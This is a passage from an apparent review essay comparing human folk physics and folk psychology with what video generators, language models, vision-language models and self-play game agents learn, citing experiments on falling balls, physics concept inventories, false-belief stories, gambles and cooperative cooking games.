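The closest experiment uses balls on hilly tracks. In *Motion Without State*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine video generators a picture of a ball and a track and compared the resulting motion with a physics simulation. A real ball is fastest at the bottom of a dip because it gains speed all the way down. If its speed depended only on the slope beneath it, it would be fastest at the steepest point. In eight of the nine generators, the ball was fastest between these two points.

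The researchers describe this with a formula in which the ball keeps returning to a preferred cruising speed:

rate of change of speed = g × downhill slope − b × (speed − cruising speed)

Here g is the strength of gravity in the video, and b controls how quickly the ball loses the effect of earlier slopes. If b is zero, the ball obeys Newton's laws. In the generated videos, the effect of earlier slopes took between 0.07 and 0.74 seconds to fade. The formula also implies that a ball on a long, straight ramp soon settles at a steady speed, and the motion of the generated balls on straight ramps was closer to steady speed than to steady acceleration.

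The generated ball returns to its cruising speed, which looks a little like Aristotle's physics as Rovelli reconstructs it, in which a body falling through water quickly reaches a constant speed. It is less like the folk belief that a push wears off, because the ball doesn't come to a stop. The generators also sent balls over 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than their starting point, which is impossible for a ball released from rest. Li, Wu and colleagues compared the videos with a simulator, so these results show how the generators depart from physics but not whether people would make the same predictions.

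Other mistakes look even less like a folk theory. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) describes a test in which two identical balls fall from different heights. They should cover equal distances in equal times, but the higher ball fell more slowly than the lower one in some generators and faster in others. Because the balls were identical, the test doesn't measure whether generators reproduce the belief that heavy things fall faster. In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), some generated balls reversed direction in mid-fall and rose with nothing pushing them.

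Folk physics also contains rules that work only in familiar conditions, and Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *NewtPhys*, found something similar when they probed ten vision models. They trained the probes to estimate the direction and strength of gravity from simulated videos with Earth's gravity. When they varied the strength from a tenth of Earth's to twice Earth's, the probes still estimated direction well, but their errors in estimating strength grew. For DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, this error rose from 14.9 to 33.3. However, the probes were trained only on Earth's gravity, so the larger errors may come from the probes rather than from a rule limited to Earth that the vision models had learned.

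Researchers already have ways to run the missing test. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) measured which of two matched videos a generator assigns a higher likelihood, by adding noise to both and checking which one it restores better. The same method could compare a video of a ball that leaves a curved tube in a straight line with a video of one that keeps curving.

The generators would first need to pass simpler tests. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 of them on pairs of possible and impossible videos. The generators preferred the impossible video in 44 to 61 per cent of pairs, while guessing would give 50 per cent. A preference for the curving ball would be weak evidence of a human-like mistake if the model also preferred many events that nobody thinks possible. These generators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

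The belief that a dropped object falls straight down would make a better test of the effect of training tasks. If someone wearing a head camera drops their keys while walking, the recording shows the keys falling almost straight down, while a fixed camera across the street would show them moving forward as they fall. Researchers could train two copies of the same network, one on each kind of footage, and test both on a new scene in which a cart drops a ball as it passes a fixed camera. If head-camera footage produces the folk error, the network trained on it should more often predict that the ball will land directly below the point where the cart released it.

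## Physics learned from human text

Footage of someone dropping their keys shows only what the keys did, while text about it also records what people expected, how a physics teacher explained the fall, and the wrong answers pupils gave in a test.

The training task rewards a model for telling these kinds of text apart. To predict how a passage continues, it helps to work out what kind of person wrote it:

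P(next words) = Σ P(kind of writer, given the passage) × P(next words, given that kind of writer)

where Σ means a sum over kinds of writer. Suppose a passage about a ball leaving a curved tube is equally likely to come from a physicist, who would always write that the ball goes straight, or from someone like McCloskey's students, a third of whom drew a curve. The best prediction is then "straight" with a probability of five in six. If the passage goes on to mention Newton, that probability should rise.

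A model could represent folk physics in detail and rarely show it. In an example from *Causal Parrots* (2023), the prompt stated that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, added that this is what most people say, and ended with "but in reality". GPT-4 continued that the two weigh the same. The prompt's wording signaled that a correction was coming, and the training task teaches a model to use such cues.

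### Students' mistakes and chatbots' mistakes

The best-known test of folk beliefs about motion is the Force Concept Inventory, a set of 30 multiple-choice questions. Many of its wrong options match common misconceptions, so a wrong answer can show which folk belief someone holds. According to *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019), these misconceptions include the ideas that a moving object must have a force pushing it along and that the larger of two objects exerts the greater force.

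Early chatbots made some of the same physics mistakes as students. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave ChatGPT a physics test, and it got 18 questions right. More than once it predicted that a pushed object would move straight in the direction of the push, regardless of how it was already moving. Schoolchildren had made the same mistake when they steered a simulated Newtonian object. In *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt found that ChatGPT stated theory accurately but often applied it wrongly, in ways familiar from students.

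ChatGPT could give an answer that fit a folk belief but explain it in an unfamiliar way. West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, gave it 23 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, replacing any pictures with written descriptions. In one, a rope whirling a ball breaks as the ball is moving north. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, chose a path that curves to the west, which looks like the folk belief that impetus keeps the ball curving. But it explained that the ball would leave along a tangent, which it took to be east, and that gravity would then pull it west. Someone with that folk belief would not reason this way. GPT-3.5 got 15 of the 23 questions right, and GPT-4, released that March, got 22, including this one.

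Later models make too few mistakes on such tests to allow much comparison, and the older tests may be in their training data. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used 21 new questions that had never been online. The questions are about how motion looks from different moving viewpoints. People get this wrong when they expect a ball dropped from a moving carrier to fall straight down. Three models from late 2025 answered each question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash was right 97 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent and GPT-5.2 73 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 got that score with its reasoning mode off, and reached about 85 per cent with it on.

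The models' remaining mistakes mostly differed from the students'. Tufino and colleagues list the most common wrong answer to each question for each model and for the students. In 20 cases a model made at least one mistake, and in seven of these its most common wrong answer matched the students', about as many matches as choosing at random among three wrong options would produce. In ten cases a model chose the same wrong answer more than a quarter of the time, and it never matched the students' most common one. On three questions, between 32 and 40 per cent of students chose the same wrong answer, which none of the models ever chose.

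Most of the models' errors came from misreading the drawings. In one question, a drone crosses a river at right angles to a passing boat. GPT-5.2 misread the drone's direction all 30 times, but its physics was correct for the direction it had read. Wording also caused errors. GPT-5.2 got one question wrong 97 per cent of the time when the English translation used "comoving", which physicists associate with relativity. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was right 80 per cent of the time.

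Folk errors may decline because the structure of the world shapes good models, in which case better models should lose the errors. But training tasks could also explain the decline. The training text contains corrections as well as errors, and developers fine-tune chatbots to give answers that people prefer, which on a physics test are usually the correct ones. We cannot use these results to distinguish between the two explanations.

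Asking a model for folk physics is a better way to test whether the model still contains it. West told ChatGPT to answer like a pupil who had never studied physics. One question was about a truck hitting a small car. Before their course, nearly 75 per cent of West's own students had believed that the truck exerts the greater force. ChatGPT at first kept giving the physicist's answer, that the forces are equal. It gave the students' answer only when West put the instruction both before and after the question.

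Imitating students' particular mistakes is harder than imitating their level of skill. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), language models simulated school students taking mathematics tests. The models' scores predicted which questions real students would find difficult, with correlations of up to 0.82. But the simulated students' most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only 31 to 47 per cent of questions, modestly better than chance. Models that were weaker at mathematics mostly made better simulated students. Mathematics tests do not measure folk physics, but the result suggests that a model can learn how often people make mistakes without learning which mistakes they make.

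### Worlds with different laws

By 2026, language models had learned textbook physics thoroughly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six sets of test questions that models had seemed to struggle with. Most of the supposed mistakes came from faulty questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. In the three sets drawn from public sources, only 4 of the 152 cases the physicists checked were real model errors.

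On four of the six sets, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed and removed the faulty ones, which would raise its score even if it had learned nothing more. CritPt, a set of research-level problems, gives cleaner evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32 per cent on 70 problems. The physicists worked out their own answers to 56 of them, and the model scored 83 per cent on those before anyone changed a question.

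A high score does not show how much of the physics a model recalls and how much it infers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) tried to separate the two by describing worlds with different laws. Each model read 10 or 12 observations in everyday language, such as how a block moves when someone pulls it steadily. It then had to find rules that explained them, restate the rules precisely and use them to predict new events, without words such as "inertia" or "energy". Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts per world.

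| World | Main rule | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | A push sets a body's speed, and the body stops when the push does | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's | Heavier things fall faster, and a cart stops once nobody pushes it | 6 of 15 |
| Decay | Everything measurable shrinks by 1 per cent a second | 0 of 15 |

The first two worlds are close to folk physics. In the F = mv world, for example, an object released from a moving hand drops straight down. Such a world should suit a system that relies on folk physics by default, yet in four of its five attempts there, Gemini reverted to Newton's law, under which a push changes a body's speed. In Aristotle's world, the models' rules contained disguised versions of density and acceleration. In one attempt, Claude predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air, when it should have rejected the idea of a vacuum. That standard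 is strict, since it is hard to see how a few everyday observations could rule out a vacuum.

The pass rates understate how well the models did at inference, because an attempt failed if any stage failed. Three of GPT-5.5's attempts in the F = mv world failed only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. If repetition and poor organisation had not counted, 9 of the 15 attempts would have passed. All the predictions were right in 14 of the 15.

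The decay world gives the clearest sign of recalled physics. All 60 of the models' numerical predictions there had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model had treated energy as what shrinks. For example, if a weight on a spring swings 10 centimetres to each side and the swing shrinks by 1 per cent a second, it will fall to 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. If the energy shrinks at that rate instead, the swing will still be 6.1 centimetres, because the energy depends on the square of the swing. The models had inferred that things run down, but they calculated the amounts using a relation from ordinary physics.

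Zhang tested only models, so we don't know how often physics students would slip back in the same way. *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) found a similar weakness in models that take in video. Almost all of them did much worse when the example videos broke familiar physical laws, and what they did infer came largely from the accompanying text.

### Judging block towers

Vision-language models combine physics learned from text with information from pictures. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) showed five of these models photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks and asked whether each tower was stable. People were right about 66 per cent of the time. Only GPT-4V did reliably better than chance, and only its answers were related to people's. GPT-4V's answers accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in people's answers,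 while the average human answer accounted for 35 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the gap because an average is less noisy than one model's answers.

On another task, the models had to rate from 0 to 100 how responsible one block was for holding up the others. Two answered 100 for every picture and two answered 50. These answers show neither a folk theory nor a scientific one. All five models are now long out of date.

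The same group then tested whether training could make a model's judgements more human. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-VL, on 10,000 pictures of simulated towers. One version learned from the correct answers and the other from people's answers, which were wrong for over a third of the pictures. The researchers tested both versions on new simulated towers, photographs of real towers, and pyramids of blocks, where the question was whether anything would fall if a red block were not there. The table gives each version's average agreement with people, measured with kappa.

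| Fine-tuned on | Simulated towers | Photographs | Pyramids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People's answers | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The second version agreed more with people on the simulated towers than the first did, even though it was slightly less accurate there, so greater accuracy cannot explain the increase. It must have learned something about which towers mislead people. Most of that agreement carried over to photographs, which look quite different from the training pictures, so it did not depend only on recognising simulated blocks.

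None of what the fine-tuned model learned about towers carried over to the pyramids, even though judging them requires knowing whether the remaining blocks are stable. A person's folk physics covers both questions. The model seems to have learned how people answer one question about towers, but not the understanding of support that people apply to many questions. Versions fine-tuned on both tasks did well on both, so the network was large enough to learn them. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added connections in a small model, and fuller training of a larger one might transfer better.

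### Information that does not reach the answer

A vision-language model usually has a visual encoder, which turns pictures into internal activity, and a language model, which uses that activity to produce the answer. *Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) tested where such models go wrong on GRASP, one of the collections of possible and impossible events used to test V-JEPA. The models' answers averaged no more than 54 per cent correct, compared with 50 for guessing and about 80 for people. But a probe trained on the activity of one model's visual encoder distinguished possible from impossible events with 85 per cent accuracy.

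In all nine models, probes did worse on activity from the end of the language model than on activity from the encoder. They still did better than chance, so some of the information reached the last stage without affecting the answer. The three largest models always named an object's colour correctly. People often mention colours in captions but seldom point out that a ball has failed to fall, which may be why the language model had not learned to use that information.

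The probes had an advantage because they learned from thousands of labelled clips of the same 16 scenes they were tested on. A probe could learn, for example, to label clips of one scene "impossible" when a ball is near the top of the last frame, without learning anything general about gravity. On the harder IntPhys 2, the probes did no better than chance, so the visual encoders may not have captured the necessary information. Newer models can make more use of visual input, as Gemini 3.6 Flash did when it judged almost identical scenes in Luo and colleagues' study.

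## Folk psychology in models trained on human data and in agents trained by self-play

Novels, court reports and letters explain people's actions by what they wanted and believed, so a language model has many examples of folk psychology to learn from. An agent trained purely by self-play has no such examples. It plays only with copies of itself, so it never has to predict someone who forgets, hesitates or has personal tastes. If training tasks shape folk psychology, these two kinds of system should predict people differently.

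### False-belief stories

Researchers first tested language models with stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) used 40 new tasks to test the ability to attribute mental states, which psychologists usually call "theory of mind". Each task combined a false-belief story with closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true. To solve a task, a model had to get every story right. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did at least as well as adults at recognising false beliefs and hints, but struggled to recognise a faux pas.

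Tomer Ullman had already shown that small changes to a story could make such success disappear. In one standard story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would think it held chocolate. Strachan and colleagues later found that adults sometimes fail altered stories too, so such a failure does not prove that a model works differently from people.

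A correct answer on the classic false-belief test is also weak evidence that a model understands how beliefs cause behaviour. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a model can pass by applying only the rule "people look for things where they last saw them".

Newer models handle altered stories better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and a version of Claude. The models were almost perfect on the classic stories and did well on most of the new alterations. But all four failed one in which Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. Anyone who pictures the room will expect Adu to come back and notice that the chest is bare.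 Claude classified the story as a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model applies one theory to different situations. In the first set of stories, a character can take fruit from a nearby box or walk 50 steps to a basket. In the second, the character can watch a film that starts in 5 minutes or wait 90 minutes for another. Every fruit story has a film story with the same pattern of beliefs and desires. GPT-4o's predictions for the two sets correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred beliefs and desires from an action, the beliefs correlated well across the two sets (0.78), but the desires did not (0.18).

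Muchovej and colleagues conclude that a May 2024 version of GPT-4o had no abstract theory of other minds. The two sets may be less equivalent than they look, though, because an extra 85 minutes is a much greater burden than 50 steps, and a sensible person might answer differently too. Folk psychology could also be a loose collection of rules of thumb, in which case some inconsistency would make a model more like people.

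A model can also predict what someone will do without acting on the prediction. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The computer played the employer and took into account how its choices would influence the employee. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned far less, but it caught up when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, so it could make useful predictions but did not use them unless asked. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

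### How a model keeps track of a belief

Researchers have looked inside models to find out whether they represent beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models. Probes could decode the character's belief and the true state of the world separately, so the models' internal activity distinguished between them.

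Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, went further by tracing how the information reaches the answer. In their stories, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer while Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The model first marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the word "coffee". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model finds the drink with matching marks and identifies the answer as the second drink. It then looks back for the word itself.

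The researchers tested this by moving activity into the original story from another one, where the answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. If that activity contained the word, the answer to the original question should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it contained only the position, the answer should change to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Activity from the middle layers of Llama-3-70B changed the answer to "beer", and activity from the last layers changed it to "tea". A probe alone could not have shown this, and a model that had memorised the stories would be unlikely to behave this way.

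But is this machinery for beliefs in particular? Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of problem:

- Alice sees a food truck and drives away, and then the truck moves. Where would she go to find it?
- Someone photographs the truck before it moves. Where does the photograph show it?
- A computer program copies a list before changing the original. What does the copy contain?

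A belief, a photograph and a copied list can all preserve an earlier state of the world. In the model Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers found 22 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones, that respond when a character's belief is out of date. They then measured how these heads' activity changes when a photograph or a copied list is out of date, and added that change to the model's activity while it processed stories about beliefs.

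On questions about beliefs, the change taken from photographs pushed the model towards the outdated location with 111 per cent of the effect of the change taken from beliefs. The change taken from computer code had 75 per cent of that effect. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the change taken from beliefs had 68 per cent of the full effect on questions about photographs and 36 per cent on questions about code.

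Qwen therefore seems to use partly the same abstraction for a false belief, an old photograph and a copied list. This makes sense given its training task, because a model can continue stories, news reports and programs more easily if it can tell an out-of-date record from the current state of affairs. Whether the record is in someone's head often makes no difference to the next word. People may separate beliefs from other records more sharply. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, although some researchers dispute this. The stories used in the study were simple, and Qwen may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs that the researchers did not find.

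### A folk theory or an accurate one?

Folk psychology usually predicts correctly where a character with a false belief about an object's location will look for it. A model that gives the same answer could therefore have learned either the folk theory or an accurate account of human behaviour. To tell which, we need to test it on cases where folk psychology predicts people's behaviour incorrectly.

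People often fail to choose the gamble with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. For example, a 50% chance of $12 has an expected value of $6, but many people would rather have $5 for certain. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict choices in 9,831 problems of this kind, for which they had real people's answers.

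When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the choices that maximise expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with those choices. GPT-4o's predictions correlated moderately with people's actual choices, at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to what people had chosen. GPT-4o could evidently predict less rational choices, but did not do so when asked about people.

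In a second task, the models had to infer what someone wanted from what they chose. Psychologists often model such inferences by assuming that people choose better options more often. If U is the total value of the items in an option, then

P(choosing option j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum is over all the options. Suppose someone chooses a red sweet over a blue and a green one together, and the blue and green sweets are worth 1 each. The choice has a probability of 73 per cent if the red sweet is worth 3, but only 27 per cent if it is worth 1, so it is good evidence that the person likes red sweets. Taking a red sweet when there is nothing else on offer is no evidence of this in the model.

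Liu and colleagues had language models rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item, and compared the rankings with people's. When the items were sweets, GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. But a rational model's ranking also correlated with people's, at 0.98, so GPT-4o could have matched people just by reasoning well.

The version with electric shocks is more informative. In that version, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.87 with people and 0.74 with the better of the two main rational models, which had a correlation of 0.93 with people. These figures imply a partial correlation of about 0.7 between GPT-4o and people, controlling for the rational model. GPT-4o and people therefore seem to depart from that model in similar ways.

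Liu and colleagues conclude that language models have learned how people expect others to behave, rather than how people actually behave. This is some of the best evidence that a model shares a folk theory's mistakes, but it has an important gap because the researchers did not ask people to predict other people's gambles. Earlier work suggests that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves, but perhaps not nearly as close as GPT-4o predicted.

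Text might produce this expectation partly because writers usually mention a choice with its reason and leave out the many choices that had no good reason. Liu and colleagues add that editors remove mistakes and faulty logic from books and articles. When developers fine-tune a chatbot on people's preferences, the raters may also reward answers that fit their own expectations of how people behave.

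Textbooks are another possible source, and they contain a scientific theory of choice rather than a folk one. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models play well-known games more rationally than people because their training text includes the solutions. GPT-4o's predictions about gambles were highly rational only when it reasoned step by step, so it may have been doing a textbook calculation. That would explain these predictions, but not why its inferences about electric shocks were closer to people's than to the rational model's.

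Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave language models experiments designed to reveal human biases in economic decisions. Larger or more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. These experiments tested the models' own choices, not their predictions about people.

A bias shared by people and models can also come from the wording of a story. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 language models short stories in which someone moves John's book, either while he is there or while he is away. Some stories ended with "John thinks the book is in the", and others with "John looks for the book in the". Both people and models were more likely to name the old location after "thinks" than after "looks for", whether or not John had seen the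 move. The effect in people was well within the range found in the models, so experience of how others use "thinks" could be enough to explain the effect in people.

Whether John had seen the move affected people's answers more than it affected any model's. People were right 83 per cent of the time, and the best models 75 per cent. These were fairly small open-weight models, and much larger ones might close the gap. But the result suggests that training on text alone had taught these models the bias better than it had taught them to track what John knew.

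People who know where an object is tend to overestimate the chance that a character who doesn't know will look there, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. GPT-5 did not show this bias in a study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It gave a probability of almost 100 per cent to the place where the character had left the object, regardless of what it knew about the true location. People's bias may come from difficulty ignoring what they know, rather than from a theory about minds. If so, a model could learn the folk theory from text without having that difficulty.

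### Learning from choices instead of descriptions

If a model mainly learns from text what people say about behaviour, it should learn something more accurate from records of behaviour itself. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025) is the largest test of this. It fine-tuned a language model on over 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

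Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than almost all of the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. It also did well when researchers changed the story around an experiment or altered its structure. It therefore generalised further than the small model that learned people's judgements of block towers but could not apply them to pyramids. But Centaur started from a much larger language model and was trained on many more kinds of task.

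Besides the objection that Centaur does not explain how people think, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* points out that Centaur's supporters assume without argument that a system with the right outputs has the right kind of mind. *Not Even Wrong* notes that Binz and colleagues toned down their claim to have built a unified model of cognition in the *Nature* version of their paper. In reply to the first objection, their work suggests that accurate prediction can help people find explanations. They used Centaur to identify choices that a simple theory of decision-making should have predicted but did not, and used those choices to improve the theory.

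Centaur learned to choose as people do, but people's choices differ from what people expect of one another. A perfect imitation of human gambling would contradict the folk assumption that people are rational. Centaur can therefore make more human-like choices than GPT-4o without having a more human-like folk psychology.

Models trained on observed behaviour do not always learn what infants expect. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) introduced a set of tests for AI models, and Stojnić and colleagues showed animations from it to 11-month-olds. Each test shows a model eight short scenes of a shape acting, then a ninth that either fits the shape's past behaviour or does not. Stojnić and colleagues also tested neural networks that had learned from many similar animations, and found that they did not capture the infants' expectations about goals and efficient action.

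*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a program that did much better than the neural networks on most of the tests. Its designers built in the assumption that agents have lasting preferences and tend to act efficiently, so it only had to work out what a particular agent wanted. The networks' training task may explain part of their failure. A shape's direction of motion is usually more useful than its goal for predicting where it will be a moment later. But the networks were small and trained on animations of simple shapes, so we can't tell from them what a large model could learn from watching people.

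### Cooking with a stranger

Game-playing agents provide the cleanest test of how training tasks affect the way a system predicts people, because researchers can change the training partner and keep almost everything else the same. Language models, by contrast, learn from too much text for anyone to remove the folk psychology from it and retrain them.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together by putting onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook and serving it. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others with a partner that imitated people, built from about 16 recorded games in each kitchen. Both kinds of agent used the same learning algorithm and tried to earn the same points.

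The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves and much worse with people. In a study with 60 participants, the agents trained alongside an imitation of people scored higher than the best self-play method in three of the five kitchens and about the same in the other two. The researchers also used each agent's own way of playing to predict what its human partner would do. The self-play agents predicted poorly because they played in ways that people do not.

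In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents learned to use only the top one. They waited for soup from that pot while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they always went round in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agents trained with a model that imitated people were more flexible, sometimes leading and sometimes following.

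A mistaken assumption about the other player matters less in a contest than in cooperation. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses a move that should earn it 3 points against a perfect opponent, but it gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative version, the agent chooses a move that should earn both players 8 points, but they get 1 because its partner makes a mistake. In a two-player contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that is safe against any opponent, so the agent doesn't need to know how people play.

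Carroll and colleagues' experiment shows that the training partner matters, but not that the better agents had a folk psychology. To work with the imitation of people, an agent only needed to learn its patterns of behavior, and it could treat these as part of the kitchen, like the soup's cooking time. The imitation also behaved more randomly than a self-play agent does, so practice with it may have helped partly by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not they were typical of people. The researchers thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested testing it by training a single self-play agent in many different kitchens.

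### Conventions in Diplomacy

Self-play agents can also fail with people when a game has several equally good ways to cooperate. Suppose two cooks will collide unless both keep left or both keep right. Self-play will settle on one rule and score perfectly with it. If each rule is equally likely to emerge, two agents trained separately will collide half the time. In the card game Hanabi, agents trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable, which people would be unlikely to guess.

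The board game Diplomacy has conventions of this kind on a much larger scale. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, and they need allies to do well. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes an agent that learned this game purely by self-play. Its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human games. Even agents that started from human games moved away from human-compatible strategies as self-play continued, and stopping the training early helped them play better with human-like agents.

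*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) presents a way to prevent this drift. The agent learns to favour moves that lead to good results, but pays a penalty for departing from a model of how people play. In its basic form, the method gives

P(move) ∝ P(a person would make the move) × exp(value of the move / λ)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A nine times in ten and move B once in ten, but B is worth 1 point more. If λ is 1, the agent chooses B 23 per cent of the time. If λ is 0.2, it chooses B 94 per cent of the time. The researchers entered two agents of this kind in a 200-game tournament with people, including experts, and both did very well.

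The comparison supports the task explanation, because training by self-play and training on human games led to different ways of playing under the same rules. It also counts against the idea that all good players converge on the same way of playing. An agent can play well among copies of itself and still be a poor partner for people, since the rules of Diplomacy don't determine which signals players should use.

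### Self-play that works with people

Later work has partly removed the need for human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method that trains agents with deliberately incompatible conventions and then teaches one agent to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored slightly more on average with this agent than with an expert human partner. People followed several conventions, and the one that ordinary self-play finds suited about half of the situations in which the choice mattered.

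Jha and colleagues also carried out the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained one self-play agent in a wide range of computer-generated kitchens, so it could not rely on a routine that suited only one kitchen, and found that it worked better with people (described in Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*).

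But in a simpler game, where two agents had to meet at one of two places, varied surroundings were not enough. Agents trained by self-play on many arrangements of the places did well with familiar partners but worse with unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the surroundings and the partners. They trained a group of self-play agents in many kitchens and saved copies at early, middle and late stages of training, so that some were clumsy and others skilled. They then trained a new agent to work with all these partners and to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which depends partly on what the partner does.

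The researchers tested this agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored higher than five earlier methods, including CoMeDi, even though four of them had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it as the most adaptable. None of the five methods used human data, so the study does not show whether a good model of human play would still have helped.

Zhang and colleagues could infer a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. Tracking a partner's skill is a small part of folk psychology, since people also judge a partner's ability and adjust to it. The agent probably learned to do this because its partners differed in skill and it could earn more points by adapting to them. Its task was human-like in its goal, working with strangers, but it learned without any human-produced data.

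Differences in skill are easier to handle, however, because clumsy and skilled partners both want to serve as much soup as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup earns points with fewer moves than tomato soup. A group of agents trained to score as highly as possible will all make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts to fill a pot with tomatoes, an agent trained with that group spoils the soup by adding an onion. The researchers address this by including simulated partners with preferences that the game does not reward.

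Somebody still has to decide which preferences to include, and human data are one way to find out which ones people have. Some human conventions would be even harder to reach by self-play. The developers of the Diplomacy method point out that agents that learn to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

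## What models trained on molecules, fluids and chess represent

The laws of nature and the rules of chess may constrain a learner more than conventions do. If so, a system trained on a non-human task could still learn concepts that people already have from folk theories or science.

Folk theories cover only some of these tasks. Most people have expectations about how a pendulum swings, but nobody has an untaught theory of how proteins fold. A protein model's abstractions therefore almost inevitably differ from folk ones, and comparing them with biologists' concepts is more informative.

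### Planets seen from Earth

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built a small network called SciNet, based on a simplified picture of how physicists work. One part of the network compresses observations into a few numbers, and another part must answer a question using only those numbers. The numbers don't have to describe the observations completely, as long as they contain the information needed to answer the questions.

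In simulated experiments, SciNet often learned to use quantities from physics textbooks. When trained to predict a pendulum that gradually stops swinging, it stored the frequency and the rate of damping as two separate numbers and left the numbers it didn't need at zero. To predict a collision between two particles, it used their total angular momentum.

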